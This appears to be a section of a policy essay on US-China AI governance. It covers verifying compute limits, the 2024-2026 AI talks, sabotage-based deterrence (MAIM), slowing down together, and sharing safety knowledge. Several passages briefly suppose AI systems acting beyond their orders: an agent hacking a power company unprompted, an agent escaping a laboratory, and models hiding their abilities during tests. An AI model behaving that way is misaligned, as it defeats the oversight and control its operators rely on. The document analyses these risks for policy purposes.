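*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking such a limit by looking for hidden data centres with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites. Cameras inside known data centres could help show whether anyone had removed or tampered with chips. Whistleblowers could reveal secret projects that satellites missed, as Pasechnik did for biological weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes protecting trade secrets by having inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has disabled their remote monitoring. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, such checks would reveal a violation without revealing much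 else.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal tools for verifying agreements were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. Willing governments could therefore start verification before the tools were finished. But greater access also increases the security risks, so the countries that trust each other least would have the most trouble using this substitute.

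Checks that rely on finding large data centres may also become less effective. Developers are getting better at spreading training across many smaller sites, which are harder to find. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. If a dangerous system needed 10,000 chips today, and better algorithms halved that number every year, it would need about 1,250 chips in three years and only about 10 in ten years. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites, so an agreement that relied on counting chips would mainly delay such systems.

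Exchanging safety knowledge avoids most of these problems. A country that receives a method for controlling AI can test it on its own models without inspecting anyone's data centres. It can't be sure its rival will use the method, but the rival has its own reasons to avoid a disaster.

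## What rivals have agreed, and could enforce, on controlling AI

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so the main change was that China had joined. The two leaders set up no way to check the promise, and it restricts only one use of AI. A government could keep the promise while building any AI system, including one that advised the president on whether to launch.

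In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two countries held the first round that September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese ministry's account). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out American restrictions on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

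Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The American list, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), closely matches the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both include a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round by the end of November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

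The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says the leaders agreed to use that term, but they appear as the "AI Dialogue" on the Chinese list. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The American name therefore refers to AI in general and doesn't mean the two governments are negotiating about systems far beyond human ability.

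If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without anyone ordering it to, China might take this for an attack, and a prompt warning through the channel could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By contrast, a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required each to immediately report any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war.

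A channel also works only if both governments use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. A government might be reluctant to report an AI incident because it would have to admit that one of its laboratories had lost control of something, and could reveal what its systems can do.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September texts mention neither. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that even the dialogue he described included no commitment to slow AI down.

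Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but no written statement after the talks included it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military AI. It reports only that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

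Bessent's wording also varied. In the interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of any "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it would cover an officer who has five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

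BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement at Shenzhen on guardrails, but gives no details of them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Meeting | What both governments wrote | What only one side said | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | None |
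| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | US: the leaders will call AI "super intelligence" | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific commitment on AI | US: humans must be involved in military decisions. China: AI must stay under human control | None |

So far, the two governments have opened communication and accepted a limit on one use of AI, but they have kept competing over everything else. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its chip restrictions, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

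### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the United States and China already restrain each other this way, and they call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

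They start with how a state's rivals would see its attempt to build superintelligence first. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone may die. If it keeps control, its rivals will be at its mercy. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a state that expects them to succeed has no reason to try. The rivals could respond in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
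2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for instance by tampering with training data so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step is probably unnecessary. They also think a state could not protect its project for long, because data centres above ground are defenceless against hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars.

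The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM requires a state to act before its rival finishes its project, while a nuclear power only has to respond to an attack. The threat to act early has to be believable and likely to work.

One of these two conditions can hold without the other. In the earlier example where each state loses 20 points in a disaster, a state gets 5.5 by racing alone, its rival gets −11.5, and each gets 4 if both hold back. Suppose that successful sabotage leaves the racer with −2 and its rival with 0, minus whatever the rival loses by attacking. If the rival is sure to attack, the racer does better to hold back only if the attack has more than a 20 percent chance of working. Before subtracting those losses, the rival gains 11.5 points from a successful attack. If it loses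 1 point by launching a secret cyberattack, it does better to attack when the chance of success is above about 9 percent. If it loses 6 points by launching a missile strike, because of the likely retaliation, the chance has to be above 52 percent.

A cyberattack with a 15 percent chance of success would therefore be worth trying but would deter nobody. A missile strike with a 40 percent chance would deter the racer if it believed the threat, but the rival would be foolish to launch one. Deterrence works best when the rival can use sabotage at little loss to itself and the sabotage is fairly reliable, which supports the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues that states should prepare more cyberattacks.

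### Whether sabotage would keep the peace

A state would have to find a rival's AI project before sabotaging it, and would have as much trouble as an inspector in telling what a data centre was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying is easy, since one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging software Slack would expose most AI companies. This is probably true today, but they also want companies to protect their models from terrorists, and better security would keep out foreign intelligence services too. States might then need inspections instead of spying. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules.

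It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human help. AI already does a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, and there may be no clear moment when it takes over the rest. A state that waited for proof might act too late, but if it attacked early it might destroy a data centre that was only running chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues say a project can expect sabotage if any rival considers its risk unacceptable, but governments may disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Some AI researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent and still work on AI.

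Past attempts at sabotage mostly just delayed their targets. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts believe the United States and Israel built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. A one-year delay could matter a great deal in AI, but the attacker would have to keep succeeding against a more careful victim. Tampering with an AI's training could also make the AI harder to control, which would worsen the danger the attack was meant to prevent if the attacker feared losing control.

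The greatest danger is escalation. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. These cases suggest that states are much more willing to attack a weak country's project than a strong one's.

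Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to reduce this danger. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they would attack and how, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. These measures would help, but warnings can't make secret sabotage easy to recognise, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. A state whose run had failed might not realise that anyone had stopped it, or might blame its rival for a fault in its own software.

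MAIM does not seem to have slowed ordinary progress. American and Chinese companies have built much stronger systems since the paper appeared. Its defenders could answer that nobody has yet made an open bid for dominance, but then MAIM would be tested only late, when both governments had the least time to think. Sabotage might be more useful for enforcing an agreement, because the agreement could define violations in advance and inspectors could look for them.

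### Slowing down together

Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing the frontier. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. They have a point, since a limit on the most advanced models would stop challengers from overtaking Anthropic or OpenAI. But the limit would also cost both companies money, and a proposal can be right even if it benefits whoever made it.

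Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he thinks China could pull ahead and then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

American companies could therefore use their lead to slow down without falling behind. With a six-month lead and China advancing at full speed, they could work at half speed for a year, or at 80 percent of full speed for two and a half years, before China caught up. The lead might last longer in practice, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy. Even so, a few months of extra safety research may not be enough. For a longer slowdown, China would have to slow down too.

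In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei doesn't do enough to show that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Amodei does not explain how large the lead would have to be, how long it would have to last, or how a better model would produce military dominance. Drones, for example, require factories, minerals and trained engineers besides better models. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control and his assumption, when discussing China, that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them.

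Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard also worries that China might act first, perhaps by attacking Taiwan, before the United States gains the overwhelming advantage that he thinks Amodei wants. This makes it hard to seek both an American lead and joint restraint. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay six months ahead, and China would be agreeing to remain behind. In the 1960s, the countries without nuclear weapons refused a similar position until they got something in return.

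Amodei could reply that the two goals belong to different stages. The lead gives American companies time to slow down alone, and gives China a reason to negotiate. A fixed gap can be part of a stable bargain, as in Stafford and Trager's model, but there the leader has to share knowledge to keep its lead. The United States is tightening its chip restrictions and has kept them out of the talks on AI, although access to chips is probably what China would most want in exchange for slowing down.

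The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and prominent Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao. One advantage of a ban over pacing is that neither country would have to accept defeat, because nobody would win. But the statement is only a few lines long and does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or what would happen to a country that broke the ban.

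Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic for two reasons. Many proposals would halt AI once it showed dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Without verification, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. The first objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, which would let armed forces keep their hacking tools and forbid only systems they might not be able to control. The second still applies to such a ban, although signatories could reply that they are asking governments to make an enforceable agreement rather than trust each other.

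No court could force the United States or China to comply with such an agreement. If one of them cheated, the other could resume its own work, cut off chips or other supplies, or sabotage the project. Resuming work is the most believable response because a state would want to do it anyway, but it works only if the state discovers the cheating before its rival has gained too much. Hendrycks and colleagues think treaties will fail without the threat of force. Deterrence used in this way and an agreed slowdown would support each other.

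### Sharing safety knowledge

A state can share a way to prevent accidents without slowing down or trusting its rival to slow down. But the same knowledge may help the rival build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

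Verification tools are a good candidate for joint development because neither side can use them to win the race, and both have to trust them. If American and Chinese engineers designed a monitoring device together, both could check it for hidden flaws. Sharing protocols, such as rules for what to do when an AI agent escapes from a laboratory, would reveal little about how to build such an agent.

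Other kinds of safety knowledge are harder to separate from capabilities, because a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it more useful, including to an army. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI using people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI do what people want. Five years later, the technique helped turn language models into ChatGPT.

| Knowledge | How it could prevent a disaster | How it could help a rival compete |
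|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Each side can check that the other has stopped | Very little |
| Emergency protocols | People respond faster to an accident | Very little |
| Incident reports | Other laboratories can look for the same fault | They may reveal a weakness or a secret system |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Developers find problems before release | Some tests contain hazardous information |
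| Training methods for obedient AI | Loss of control becomes less likely | The AI becomes more useful |

The testing practices that Bessent hopes to exchange fall somewhere in the middle. Two governments could safely compare how long they test a model, who does the testing, and how they check whether it is hiding its abilities. They would be wise not to exchange test questions about making a virus more lethal, but they could describe the general method and let each side write its own.

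A training method that greatly reduced the risk of losing control of AI would be the most valuable thing to share, but also the most tempting to keep secret. Sharing it would probably be worthwhile if it made a rival's AI 5 percent more useful but halved the chance that the AI would kill everyone. But officials might not be able to estimate either number, and a company that had spent a billion dollars on the method might object to sharing it.

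Companies and universities already publish a lot of safety research that people in both countries can read, so an official exchange would add most by covering what companies keep private, such as serious failures inside their laboratories.

### What each approach requires governments to believe

A zero-sum view of the race weakens deterrence less than it weakens the other two approaches. A state that fears losing has reason to sabotage its rival's project even if it doesn't believe that AI could escape control. But deterrence still depends on both states having something of their own to lose. Suppose that in the sabotage example both states cared only about the gap between them, and that attacking set the rival back 1 point. A failed attack would leave the racer 18 points ahead, and a successful one would leave it 1 point behind. Racing would then be worth the risk unless the attack had about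 a 95 percent chance of success, compared with 20 percent before. The rival would attack if it had even a 6 percent chance of succeeding. A purely zero-sum view therefore makes sabotage more likely but much less effective as a deterrent.

Agreed slowing depends most on a shared belief in common disaster. Without that belief, the leader would be giving up a victory for nothing.

Sharing safety knowledge requires less agreement. The state that shares has to believe that an accident in its rival's laboratories could harm it too, and the rival has to take the danger seriously enough to use what it receives. A state that cares strongly about relative gains may still refuse to share. In the first example of publishing a safety method, the publisher gained 1 point overall and its rival gained 3. If a state subtracts a fraction w of its rival's gain from its own, it values publishing at 1 − 3w, so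 it would keep the method to itself if w were more than a third.

Governments can accept some cooperation even if they see the race as nearly zero-sum. In September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later, he proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials.

Each side seems to think the danger comes mainly from the other. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, while according to Rapley, Chinese authorities regard runaway superintelligence as mainly an American problem. People who believe this have little reason to slow their own laboratories but good reason to help make their rival's safer.
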